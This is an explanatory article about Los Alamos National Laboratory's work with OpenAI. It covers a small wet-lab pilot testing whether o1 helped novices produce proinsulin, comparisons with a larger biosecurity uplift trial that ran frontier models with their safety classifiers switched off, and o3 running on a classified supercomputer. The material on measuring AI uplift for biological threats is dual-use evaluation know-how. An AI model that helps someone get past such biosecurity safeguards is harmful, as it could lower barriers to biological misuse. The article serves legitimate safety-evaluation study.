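# Los Alamos National Laboratory and its partnerships with frontier AI developers

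## What is Los Alamos, and why does it work with AI developers?

Los Alamos National Laboratory is a United States nuclear weapons laboratory in the high desert of northern New Mexico. According to the lab's *Our History*, it began in 1943 solely to design and build an atomic bomb. It was part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that produced the first nuclear weapons. Since 2024 the lab has also worked with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They first studied whether a chatbot could help people do hands-on biology, and in 2025 they agreed to put OpenAI's models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that was due to move to a classified network. Much of the later work is secret, and most of what the public knows comes from the lab and OpenAI themselves, so it matters who made each claim and whether anyone has documented it.

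The lab belongs to the US Department of Energy (DOE). Within the department it answers to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal and also oversees the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. A contractor, Triad National Security, runs the lab and employs most of the people there. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab* describes a site of almost 40 square miles with nearly 900 facilities, 13 of them nuclear, and lists the lab as both a design agency and a production agency for nuclear weapons. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the lab had a budget of $5.28 billion and 16,487 regular employees, according to its *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026).

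Nuclear weapons would receive 86% of the roughly $7 billion the government requested for Los Alamos for fiscal year 2027, and DOE's science programmes would receive 0.61%, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request*, a breakdown by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Much of the weapons work is stockpile stewardship, which means keeping nuclear weapons safe and working without explosive tests. Scientists simulate a weapon's behaviour on supercomputers, using data from old tests and new experiments. The new measurements come from two accelerator facilities on the site, according to *What and Why* (Dickman, 2025), an article in the lab's magazine. Because the lab is not allowed to detonate nuclear weapons to test them, it needs very large computers, which is part of the reason an AI company's software could be useful to it.

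*The Blueprint of Living Things* (McDonald, 2026) traces biology research at Los Alamos to the 1940s, when the government wanted to know what radiation did to the human body. The lab's scientists studied tissue first, then cells, then DNA. In the 1960s one of them built a device for counting and sorting cells that led to the modern flow cytometer, now standard equipment in medical research. In 1979 a team under the physicist Walter Goad set up a database of DNA sequences that became GenBank, the public archive that biologists still use. The lab sequenced chromosome 16 and parts of chromosome 5 for the Human Genome Project, and it has kept a database of HIV sequences since 1986. So by 2024 it had biologists and weapons specialists working at the same site.

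Those two groups share a problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), the paper that eventually came out of the OpenAI work, describes it. Governments can restrain nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. They can't restrain biological threats in the same way, because the starting materials occur in nature and the equipment is common. Biotechnology is also dual use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. The steps that turn bacteria into a source of medicine could also help someone make a toxin. One of the main remaining barriers is the skill required, and a chatbot that can supply that skill lowers the barrier.

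### The agreement of July 2024

On 10 July 2024 the lab and OpenAI each announced that they would measure this together. They planned to test a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, for uplift. Uplift is how much better a person performs with an AI system than without it. Neither announcement gave a price, a number of participants or a date for results. A year later the lab described some of the terms in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). OpenAI had provided models and insight into how they worked, while the lab had provided technical expertise and the experimental design. By the lab's account, the money came from its own research and development programme, not from OpenAI.

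Both partners tied the work to *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to produce a plan for testing AI models and to start carrying it out, as far as law and funds allowed. At a minimum, the secretary had to develop tools for judging whether a model's output could amount to a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, or a threat to nonproliferation, energy security or critical infrastructure. The secretary was to do this solely to guard against such threats, and to consult private AI companies where appropriate. This passage doesn't name the laboratories, but the department's scientists and computers are there, so the partners' claim that the order gave the labs a role is a fair reading. Neither partner mentioned the 270-day deadline, which fell on 26 July 2024, sixteen days after the announcement.

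President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of others listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The government continued to test AI models under other arrangements. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department, had already formed a taskforce on national security risks under a separate presidential memorandum. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten DOE laboratories among its first members, including Los Alamos. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and made it responsible for unclassified evaluations of AI models, including biosecurity evaluations, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). The Los Alamos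 study also continued after the revocation. It relied on an arrangement between the lab and a company, and on the lab's own funds, so it probably never needed the order.

### From written answers to the laboratory bench

OpenAI had already run one study of biological risk from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and that study's limits explain the design of the new one. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the company recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Everyone wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Outside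 specialists scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups are also hard to compare because OpenAI gave the experts a special research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". When Los Alamos described it in July, it left out "at most" and did not mention that the differences were not statistically significant.

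The larger problem was that the study involved no laboratory work. OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat and that it had not tested whether anyone could physically make one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that OpenAI's conclusion might be overstated, and said the same of a study by the think tank RAND, which had tested whether people could produce a plan for an attack. One of OpenAI's scores did include marks for "tacit information", the small details that make a procedure work. But Romero-Severson and colleagues use "tacit knowledge" to mean what people usually acquire only through years of practice, and a written answer is a poor measure of that.

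The lab made the point more plainly in a statement to the news site Gizmodo, printed in *OpenAI Partners With Los Alamos Lab to Save Us From AI*. Someone may know that cells must stay sterile while they grow and still find it very hard to keep them sterile without experience. The lab compared this to kicking a football or painting a picture. A written test may therefore exaggerate the danger, if people cannot act on a model's guidance, or miss it, if the model is good at coaching someone through a task. A later and larger wet-lab trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), provides evidence for the first possibility. It found a gap between how models score on benchmarks and how much they help novices in practice.

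So the new experiment would take place in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical materials. OpenAI (2024) named three kinds of task it might include:

- transformation, which means getting foreign genetic material into a host organism
- cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and multiplying outside the body
- cell separation, for example by spinning a sample in a centrifuge

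All of these are routine and, with the right materials, harmless. They were meant to stand in for more complex procedures that volunteers should not practise. The researchers planned to measure how much the model improved people's accuracy and their chances of finishing.

The model was to be GPT-4o, which could take in images and speech as well as text. OpenAI also planned to test a real-time voice system that it had not yet released. A beginner who did not know the name of a piece of equipment could point a camera at it and ask. OpenAI expected this to speed up learning, which is plausible because describing an unfamiliar machine in writing takes skill.

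The two announcements differ on who would take part. OpenAI said the experiment would include "both experts and novices". The Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announcement mentions only experts when describing the experiment, although it earlier names the danger as AI that could "lower the barrier of entry for non-experts". The federal order defines a dangerous model in almost the same words. The difference matters because a trial on experts can show whether AI makes capable people faster or more accurate, but not whether it lets people do work they previously couldn't, which was the lab's stated worry. In the end the lab recruited only beginners and replaced the multimodal model with o1, a text-based one.

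### What each side wanted

OpenAI needed evidence for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking, forecasting and guarding against the risks of its models. Its January study had not measured laboratory skill, and Los Alamos had the laboratories and biologists to do so. OpenAI also wanted to show that its models were good for science. Its announcement opens with scientists using AI safely to advance research, and soon mentions two customers, the drug maker Moderna and the health company Color Health. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Partners With Los Alamos to Test AI’s Value for Lab Work* (2024) described the agreement as one of a series of OpenAI announcements meant to showcase its technology in healthcare and biotech.

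Gizmodo took a harsher view. Its reporter counted five uses of "threat" or "threats" in the lab's text and one in OpenAI's, and guessed that the company might be uncomfortable admitting that terrorists could use its product. The texts do differ in tone, but the guess is weaker, since OpenAI had published a study on GPT-4 and biological threats less than six months earlier and its July announcement mentions dual-use concerns.

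The lab's first aim was to measure a risk. Erick LeBrun, a research scientist there, called the dangers of advanced AI in biology "largely unexplored" and wanted a framework that would work for both current and future models. The lab told Gizmodo that the pilot should show both how AI could help science and whether it would let a bad actor do something harmful. One experiment can test both because they involve the same skills.

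The second aim was to know the technology early, though the best evidence for this dates from after the agreement. In a March 2025 interview, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), the then director of the lab's National Security AI Office said the new reasoning models made him feel "like we're behind". He said companies were so far ahead, and spending so much, that working with them was "the only possible path". He had reservations, and warned that leaving AI wholly to private industry could produce a very different country. That November, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argued in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that advances in AI threaten the assumptions under US defence planning, a belief that would lead people who hold it to want to handle the newest models themselves.

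The lab also has a financial interest in convincing Congress that AI matters. In a 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, its government affairs staff ask for sustained investment in the lab's own AI work. Lab officials may still be right about AI's importance.

Two units carried out the work inside the lab. The first was AIRTAG, which the lab had set up to study the benefits and risks of AI. Los Alamos expands the name as the AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group, but OpenAI's announcement quotes Nick Generous, a Los Alamos manager, calling it the AI Risks Technical Assessment Group, so the discrepancy may have originated at the lab. The second unit, the National Security AI Office, appears later in the record. Pruet was its director by the time of the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announcement about Venado, and Generous also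 belonged to it by the end of that year. The office coordinates the lab's many AI projects, and under Pruet it sought partnerships with universities and technology companies.

### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: President Biden orders the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for testing AI models.
- 10 July 2024: Los Alamos and OpenAI announce their biology study.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 order.
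- 30 January 2025: Los Alamos announces an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado.
- 15 December 2025: Los Alamos researchers date their paper on the biology study.

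## Did ChatGPT help beginners in the biology laboratory?

ChatGPT may have helped a little, but the study was too small to tell. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested ten people, five with OpenAI's o1 model and five without it. The o1 group did better by one or two people, depending on how one counts, and a gap that small easily arises by chance. The researchers call the work a pilot and say it had too few people for a statistically significant result. They learned more about how beginners use a chatbot in the lab, and how to run such a study, than about whether the chatbot helps.

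### The experiment

All ten volunteers were Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The o1 group typed questions at a terminal. The researchers encouraged them to use "deep research", a mode in which ChatGPT searches the web at length and writes a report.

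Every volunteer had to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. The task is routine and harmless, and it took three days. On day one the volunteers put a ready-made piece of DNA into the bacteria and left them to grow overnight. On day two they picked bacteria that had taken up the DNA, grew more of them and switched on the proinsulin gene. On day three they collected the cells, which the lab checked for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. The lab supplied the materials, and a technician had already confirmed that the procedure worked, but the volunteers had to find out for themselves how to do it.

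Each person had two attempts. Observers watched for safety, and the researchers kept the volunteers apart so that they couldn't copy one another. When someone got stuck, a specialist stepped in, for instance by helping to word another prompt without giving away the next step. This let the researchers see more of each person's work, but the results don't include how much help each group received, so the specialists may have widened or narrowed the gap between the groups. The help also made the test less like the threat the researchers had in mind, which was someone working mostly alone.

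The study had funding from the lab and used OpenAI's models. A laboratory fellowship supported Romero-Severson, and two OpenAI employees, Miles Wang and Tejal Patwardhan, provided technical help. The researchers declare no other conflicts of interest, although the lab had by then agreed to run OpenAI's models on its own supercomputer.

### Experts, cameras and red buttons

The pilot left out the experts and GPT-4o's vision and voice, which were all part of the plan OpenAI had announced in 2024. In Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024), Patwardhan, then a technical lead on OpenAI's preparedness team, looked forward to "a real-world setting where scientists would actually use this model", which the pilot could not provide without experts.

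While developing the study, the researchers tried a multimodal version of ChatGPT because they thought untrained people might follow spoken and visual guidance more easily than text. But volunteers generally found it distracting and went back to reading. Some said the AI interrupted with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some struggled to give the camera a good view of the bench. It also gave bad advice about equipment, repeatedly telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The researchers called this the "red-button problem".

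An error like that can be worse in the laboratory than in a written answer. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, warns that a confident but wrong instruction can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely.

Switching to o1 seemed to fix the problem, though the researchers give no error counts for either model. Users complained that o1's answers were too long and detailed, and that sifting through them slowed the work. OpenAI had billed the study as the first laboratory test of a multimodal frontier model, but it produced only some useful observations and no results to compare with a control group. Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and voice to be essential to an AI lab assistant. They attribute some of the trouble to an unpolished interface and note that they gave volunteers only general instructions.

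They also see a possible safeguard. If beginners rely on a model to operate equipment, its developer could make it refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory machines. Such refusals would probably frustrate students more than they would hinder attackers, since manuals and videos contain much of the same information. In the larger trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

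### The results

Nine of the ten volunteers got through day one on their first attempt. Day two was harder, and three of the four internet users who reached it failed, compared with two of the five o1 users. Everyone who reached day three passed it, so any advantage from o1 would have come on day two.

| Outcome | Internet only | o1 and internet | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | p ≈ 0.52 |
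| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | p = 1 |
| Made proinsulin, confirmed by mass spectrometry | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | p = 1 |

These counts come from the paper's table of individual results, which doesn't quite match its text. The text mentions one internet user who succeeded on the second attempt, while the table lists two. The table must be right, because the text's total of three out of five requires two such successes. One of those two users skipped day one on the second attempt, as did another internet user, who failed again. Both o1 users who needed a second attempt started from the beginning. Skipping day one probably made little difference, since almost everyone passed it.

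One person in each group finished all three days but produced no detectable proinsulin. The researchers defined success as detecting proinsulin, so the last row is arguably the fairest comparison. *Press the Red Button, Dave* cites the first row, which is the most favorable to o1.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose o1 made no difference, so the same four people would have finished on their first attempt in either group. There are 252 ways to divide ten people into two groups of five, and 132 of them would give a gap of two or more. So p is 132/252, or about 0.52, whereas researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. In the other two rows the total number of successes is odd, so a gap of one was the smallest possible.

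With five people in each group, only a gap of four or five people could have reached statistical significance. By the standard formula, a study needs about 23 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 20% and 60%. That would be a remarkably large effect, and detecting a smaller one would take many more people. The pilot therefore can't show that o1 was useless either.

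Los Alamos National Laboratory described the results less carefully in its July 2025 summary, published five months before the date on the paper. The summary says the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". In the paper, the researchers call the results "consistent with" uplift and say that measuring it would take more participants. The summary does not mention the control group or give the number of volunteers. It also describes people making and purifying insulin, whereas the volunteers made proinsulin and did not have to purify it. Even if "ways" is read generously to mean the mechanisms of uplift and not its size, most of what the researchers recorded about mechanisms concerns the AI hindering the volunteers.

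### How should researchers measure uplift?

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that nobody has defined uplift well enough to measure it. General definitions, such as the one in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), don't specify which capability matters or whose. The Los Alamos team argues that an explicit threat model should settle this by describing who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. The measure might simply be whether an attacker can complete the task if they want to cause a public disturbance, while for one targeting particular people it might be how much of a harmless stand-in for a toxin they can make.

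They then list five properties of a good test procedure, in order of importance:

- Safe: neither the materials nor any likely mistake creates a hazard.
- Resolving: few or no people can finish without AI, so there is room for AI to make a difference.
- Representative: the task and equipment fit the threat model.
- Segmented: a person who fails one stage can still attempt the next.
- Objective: the outcome depends on measurements more than on an observer's judgement.

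The pilot had two clear weaknesses by these standards. Internet users mostly managed the task, with some help, which left little room to detect a benefit from o1. And because each stage depended on the one before, only one internet user reached day three on the first attempt. The team doubts that finding a perfect procedure is worth the effort. It suggests choosing one that suits the threat and making it harder by cutting the time, withholding some materials or mislabelling samples. That might work, although the study would then partly measure how well people spot a planted fault.

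More contentiously, the researchers recommend giving up on formal hypothesis testing. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, that success is too hard to measure, and that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. They would rather record mistakes in detail at every stage and give observations of how people use the AI the same weight as the numbers.

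Their rule for sample size follows from this. The AI group should have about 1/q people, where q is the probability that an attacker gives up on the AI after a recent failure. For a very determined attacker with a q of 1%, that means 100 people. The reasoning seems to be that such a person would try about 100 times, so the study should be able to catch a success that happens once in 100 tries. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and reaching 95% takes about 300 people. One person making 100 attempts would also learn along the way, unlike 100 people who each try once. The rule also doesn't set a size for the control group, and without controls nobody can tell whether the AI caused a success.

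That last problem applies to the case for description in general. Differences between people are a good reason to randomise many of them, because the differences then tend to even out between the groups. Researchers can learn how a model misleads people by watching a volunteer hunt for a red button, but not whether that volunteer would have done better without the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Amazon researchers, takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that evaluators should set thresholds in advance and count uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. However, the paper's own study scored written attack plans, the kind of evidence Los Alamos had set out to improve on.

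When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had to decide whether to treat it as "High" capability in biology, a rating that triggers extra safeguards and applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but chose the High rating as a precaution. The lab had already announced the pilot's findings by then, so they evidently hadn't settled the question. OpenAI mentions the work with Los Alamos among its partnerships in its post on preparing for future AI capabilities in biology, and it may have used the results internally.

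### A trial fifteen times larger

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is a good test of the disagreement because it reports the kind of trial that the Los Alamos team doubted was worth attempting. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks, with no expert to consult, on five tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the study as the largest and longest in-person randomised trial on AI and biology.

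Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Those with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped somewhat, but it may not have helped at all, and it probably didn't triple the success rate.

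The trial gives some support to the Los Alamos view. Even with 153 people, it lacked statistical power, because its designers had expected 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks and only 7% did. The more detailed records were more informative, showing the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But those records are persuasive largely because the trial had a proper control group.

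The trial also showed that large studies are feasible. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimate for one leading biology benchmark. The greater difficulty was finding capable staff, since the trial took four people more than a year. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper benchmarks can be trusted. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly recommend a few large experiments, perhaps run by a consortium, from which others could build benchmarks to use on every new model. The two sides disagree more about whether significance tests are useful than about what to do next.

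A null result still has value. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's estimates.

### Hands or bad advice?

Both studies started from the idea that a lack of practical skill is a major barrier for beginners. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) largely agree in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. They conclude from the research so far that AI helps more with digital tasks than physical ones, and cite a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it.

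Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lab inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The pilot slightly supports this, since three of five beginners finished without any AI, though they had expert help and followed a harmless, well-established procedure. The Active Site trial also slightly supports it, since more than half the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the designers had expected to be difficult.

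*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, provides stronger evidence. It draws on the Active Site participants' chat transcripts and lab notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set before joining them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that poor lab skills were the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and others had chosen the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Much of the failure came earlier, when participants were choosing pieces and methods, and a better model could have given them the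 right answer.

The Los Alamos volunteers received their DNA ready-made, so the pilot could not have exposed this kind of error. It also used a much older model than those now available. By December 2025, GPT-5 had devised changes that made a DNA-cloning procedure 79 times more efficient, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative about new models, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine jobs in interpreting raw laboratory data and compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model on it. OpenAI and Los Alamos have meanwhile moved on to designing proteins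 and catalysts with AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

A model that scores higher on computer-based tests doesn't necessarily help beginners more in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the Active Site volunteers, and handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers think a new trial could well find that models help beginners more.

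## How did OpenAI's models come to run on a classified supercomputer?

OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install a reasoning model on Venado, brought the model to Los Alamos in May, and had it running on a classified network by the end of August. Staff at three nuclear weapons laboratories use it much as other people use ChatGPT. The public evidence that it helps them is mostly claims about how much they use it.

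### The agreement of January 2025

OpenAI announced the deal on 30 January 2025 at a meeting in Washington, ten days after President Trump took office. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended along with members of Congress and representatives of the new administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The company also planned to show officials unreleased technology for the first time. Axios saw the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the new administration, and the setting supports that view.

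OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory described the deal differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) presents it as a deal with the national laboratories as a whole, which have about 15,000 scientists. It lists basic science and disease first among the uses and nuclear security later, with a promise to review each use. Los Alamos put national security in its headline. Both said that researchers from only three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model on Venado.

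OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft, its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, to deploy "o1 or another o-series model". That wording left room for o3, a stronger successor to o1 that OpenAI released before the installation. OpenAI did not explain what Microsoft would do on a supercomputer that Los Alamos already ran. The lab did not mention Microsoft in January or when it launched the model in August, so Microsoft's contribution is unclear.

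### Briefcases and a closed network

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the weights of o3, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. OpenAI had good reason to guard them, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. This account comes from a reporter who visited the lab in January 2026, and neither partner's announcements mention the delivery.

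The weights had to be on site because a computer on a closed network can't send questions to an outside data centre. When someone uses ChatGPT at home, the question travels over the internet to a data centre that holds the weights, and the answer comes back the same way.

Once the weights arrive, engineers load them into the memory of the supercomputer's graphics processors. Software splits a user's question into short pieces, called tokens, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The processors combine those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model goes through this cycle many more times before it answers, so it needs more computing power for each question.

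None of this changes the weights, so the model doesn't learn from its users. To upgrade it, someone has to bring in another set of weights. The model also can't search the public web, which volunteers in the biology pilot could do with "deep research". Unlike on its public service, OpenAI can't monitor conversations from its own offices.

Vox reported that staff at the three laboratories type questions at their desktop computers, as they would with any chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand was overwhelming from the start and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". The lab did not let Vox's reporter try the model.

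### When did Venado move?

Venado may have moved to the classified network before August 2025, the date Vox gives. When Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running, it wrote that the machine had moved "earlier this year", which would be an odd way to describe a move made that month.

Older notices also point to an earlier date. On 1 May, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the move as under way. There, Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing at the lab, said the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. A lab newsletter of 11 June, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), still put the move in the future, but it is weak evidence because it reused the text of the January announcement.

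The move therefore probably began by early May and ended before 28 August. Vox may have given the date when the lab finished the move or when it announced it, so the lab's vaguer wording is safer. Carrying the weights in briefcases also fits this timing, since it makes most sense if the machine was already offline or soon would be. But OpenAI might have insisted on hand delivery anyway to protect the weights.

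### Has the model learned nuclear secrets?

A model can handle secret data without being trained on it. A user can paste a classified report into the conversation, or a program can fetch the report from a database. The model then uses the text to answer, but its weights stay exactly as OpenAI delivered them. If engineers retrained the model on the secret data, they would adjust the weights to fit it. The weights themselves would then be a nuclear secret, because the model might reproduce parts of the data for anyone who used it.

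Public accounts describe staff chatting with o3, but none describes anyone retraining it on classified data. The idea that it was retrained comes from Vox, which writes that results from more than a thousand US nuclear tests are "now training data for artificial intelligence". That may be true of other models, since the lab trains many small, specialised ones of its own, but the article doesn't describe anyone altering o3.

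Vox also reports that the chatbot "has access" to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data, but a model can't necessarily open every file on its network. The same article describes a library of magnetic tapes with nuclear data so sensitive that the lab keeps it off any accessible network. How much of the other data o3 can reach, and whether it can fetch files without a user's help, is not public.

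### How powerful is Venado?

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the chipmaker NVIDIA built Venado with the lab and named it after a mountain in New Mexico. The supercomputer opened on 15 April 2024 with 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which joins a general-purpose processor to a graphics processor, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024). Another 920 chips have only general-purpose processors. Graphics processors do most of the computation in running a language model, so 2,560 is a better guide to Venado's capacity for AI than Vox's figure of 3,480, which counts both kinds of chip.

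The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of equations. Venado scored 98.51 petaflops, or about 98.5 million billion calculations a second, which placed it 11th in June 2024. Its score stayed the same, but it fell to 13th that November, 19th in June 2025 and 22nd in November 2025 because others had built faster machines.

The builders also advertised "10 exaflops" of AI performance for Venado, about a hundred times its ranking score. That figure uses a different scale from the ranking, on which El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer that led the list in November 2025, scored 1.8 exaflops, about 18 times Venado's score.

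The AI figure counts much simpler calculations, done with 8-bit numbers according to Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer*, while the ranking uses 64-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values. That is often precise enough for a language model, but in a long physics simulation small rounding errors can build up until the result is useless. The AI figure is also a theoretical peak that HPE, NVIDIA and the lab gave in 2022, two years before Venado opened, while the ranking score was measured.

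### What do the laboratories use it for?

In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory said it planned to use the supercomputer for studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". Plutonium's radioactivity slowly damages the metal from within, so stockpile stewardship depends partly on knowing how long the metal will last. The lab did not explain what o3 would contribute to either use.

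Vox also mentions weapons simulation and explosives. Grider described giving a simulated weapon "the disease that we want" and then blowing it up a thousand different ways. Physics programs run these simulations, and laboratories used them long before chatbots existed. A language model could help by writing simulation code, choosing which cases to run or summarising the output.

Los Alamos has built URSA, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent, which NVIDIA says runs on Venado and helps scientists form hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. NVIDIA doesn't name the language model behind URSA, so it may or may not use o3.

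Mike Lang, by then director of the lab's National Security AI Office, raised the possibility of using AI to help design a high explosive that would not go off when dropped, or one without toxic ingredients. He also hoped to make weapon components cheaper, easier and safer to manufacture. These ideas go further than upkeep because they would mean changing what is in the weapons.

### Is there evidence that it helps?

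Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote in August 2025 that the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", but it gave no measured results. The phrase can't be a count of uses of o3 on Venado, because the lab had also used it in January, months before the model's weights arrived. The lab's examples in January were energy, new materials and quantum algorithms, but by August it had replaced them with "scientific and national security missions".

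The August announcement also credits Venado with "remarkable scientific breakthroughs" in its first year, but that work came before o3. In one project, a team under the physicist Danny Perez used Venado to build machine-learning models of the forces between atoms. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the team could make a new model within 24 hours, while the calculations would otherwise have taken weeks. This benefit came from the hardware and the team's own methods, not from OpenAI's model.

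The best evidence for o3 is Grider's remark about dependence, which suggests that staff find it useful. But people can also come to depend on a tool that saves them less time than they think. The biology pilot had a control group, while the lab's announcements about Venado include no such comparison. Some of the weapons work may have produced results that the lab can't publish, but outsiders can't give it credit for those.

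In the autumn of 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory marked one year of the partnership, apparently counting from the August launch. It wrote in its news summary that laboratories "report increased use of super intelligence models on Venado". The lab uses "Super Intelligence" as the heading for all its AI news, including work on small scientific models, so the phrase doesn't imply a system more capable than people. Growing use fits Grider's account, but it is again a measure of demand.

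The word "models" could mean the lab has installed something newer than o3. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) likewise refers to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming any. As of December 2026, o3 was still the only model the lab had publicly identified there. If o3 hasn't been replaced, weapons scientists are using a model far behind the ones OpenAI sells to the public.

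### Mission and Vision

Civilian researchers lost access to Venado when it moved, and the lab plans to give them a new machine. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Announces Two New Supercomputers*, the lab chose HPE and NVIDIA in autumn 2025 to build two supercomputers, subject to funding from Congress. One, Mission, will replace an existing machine called Crossroads and be used only for classified work. The other, Vision, will succeed Venado as a computer for open science in fields such as materials, energy and medicine.

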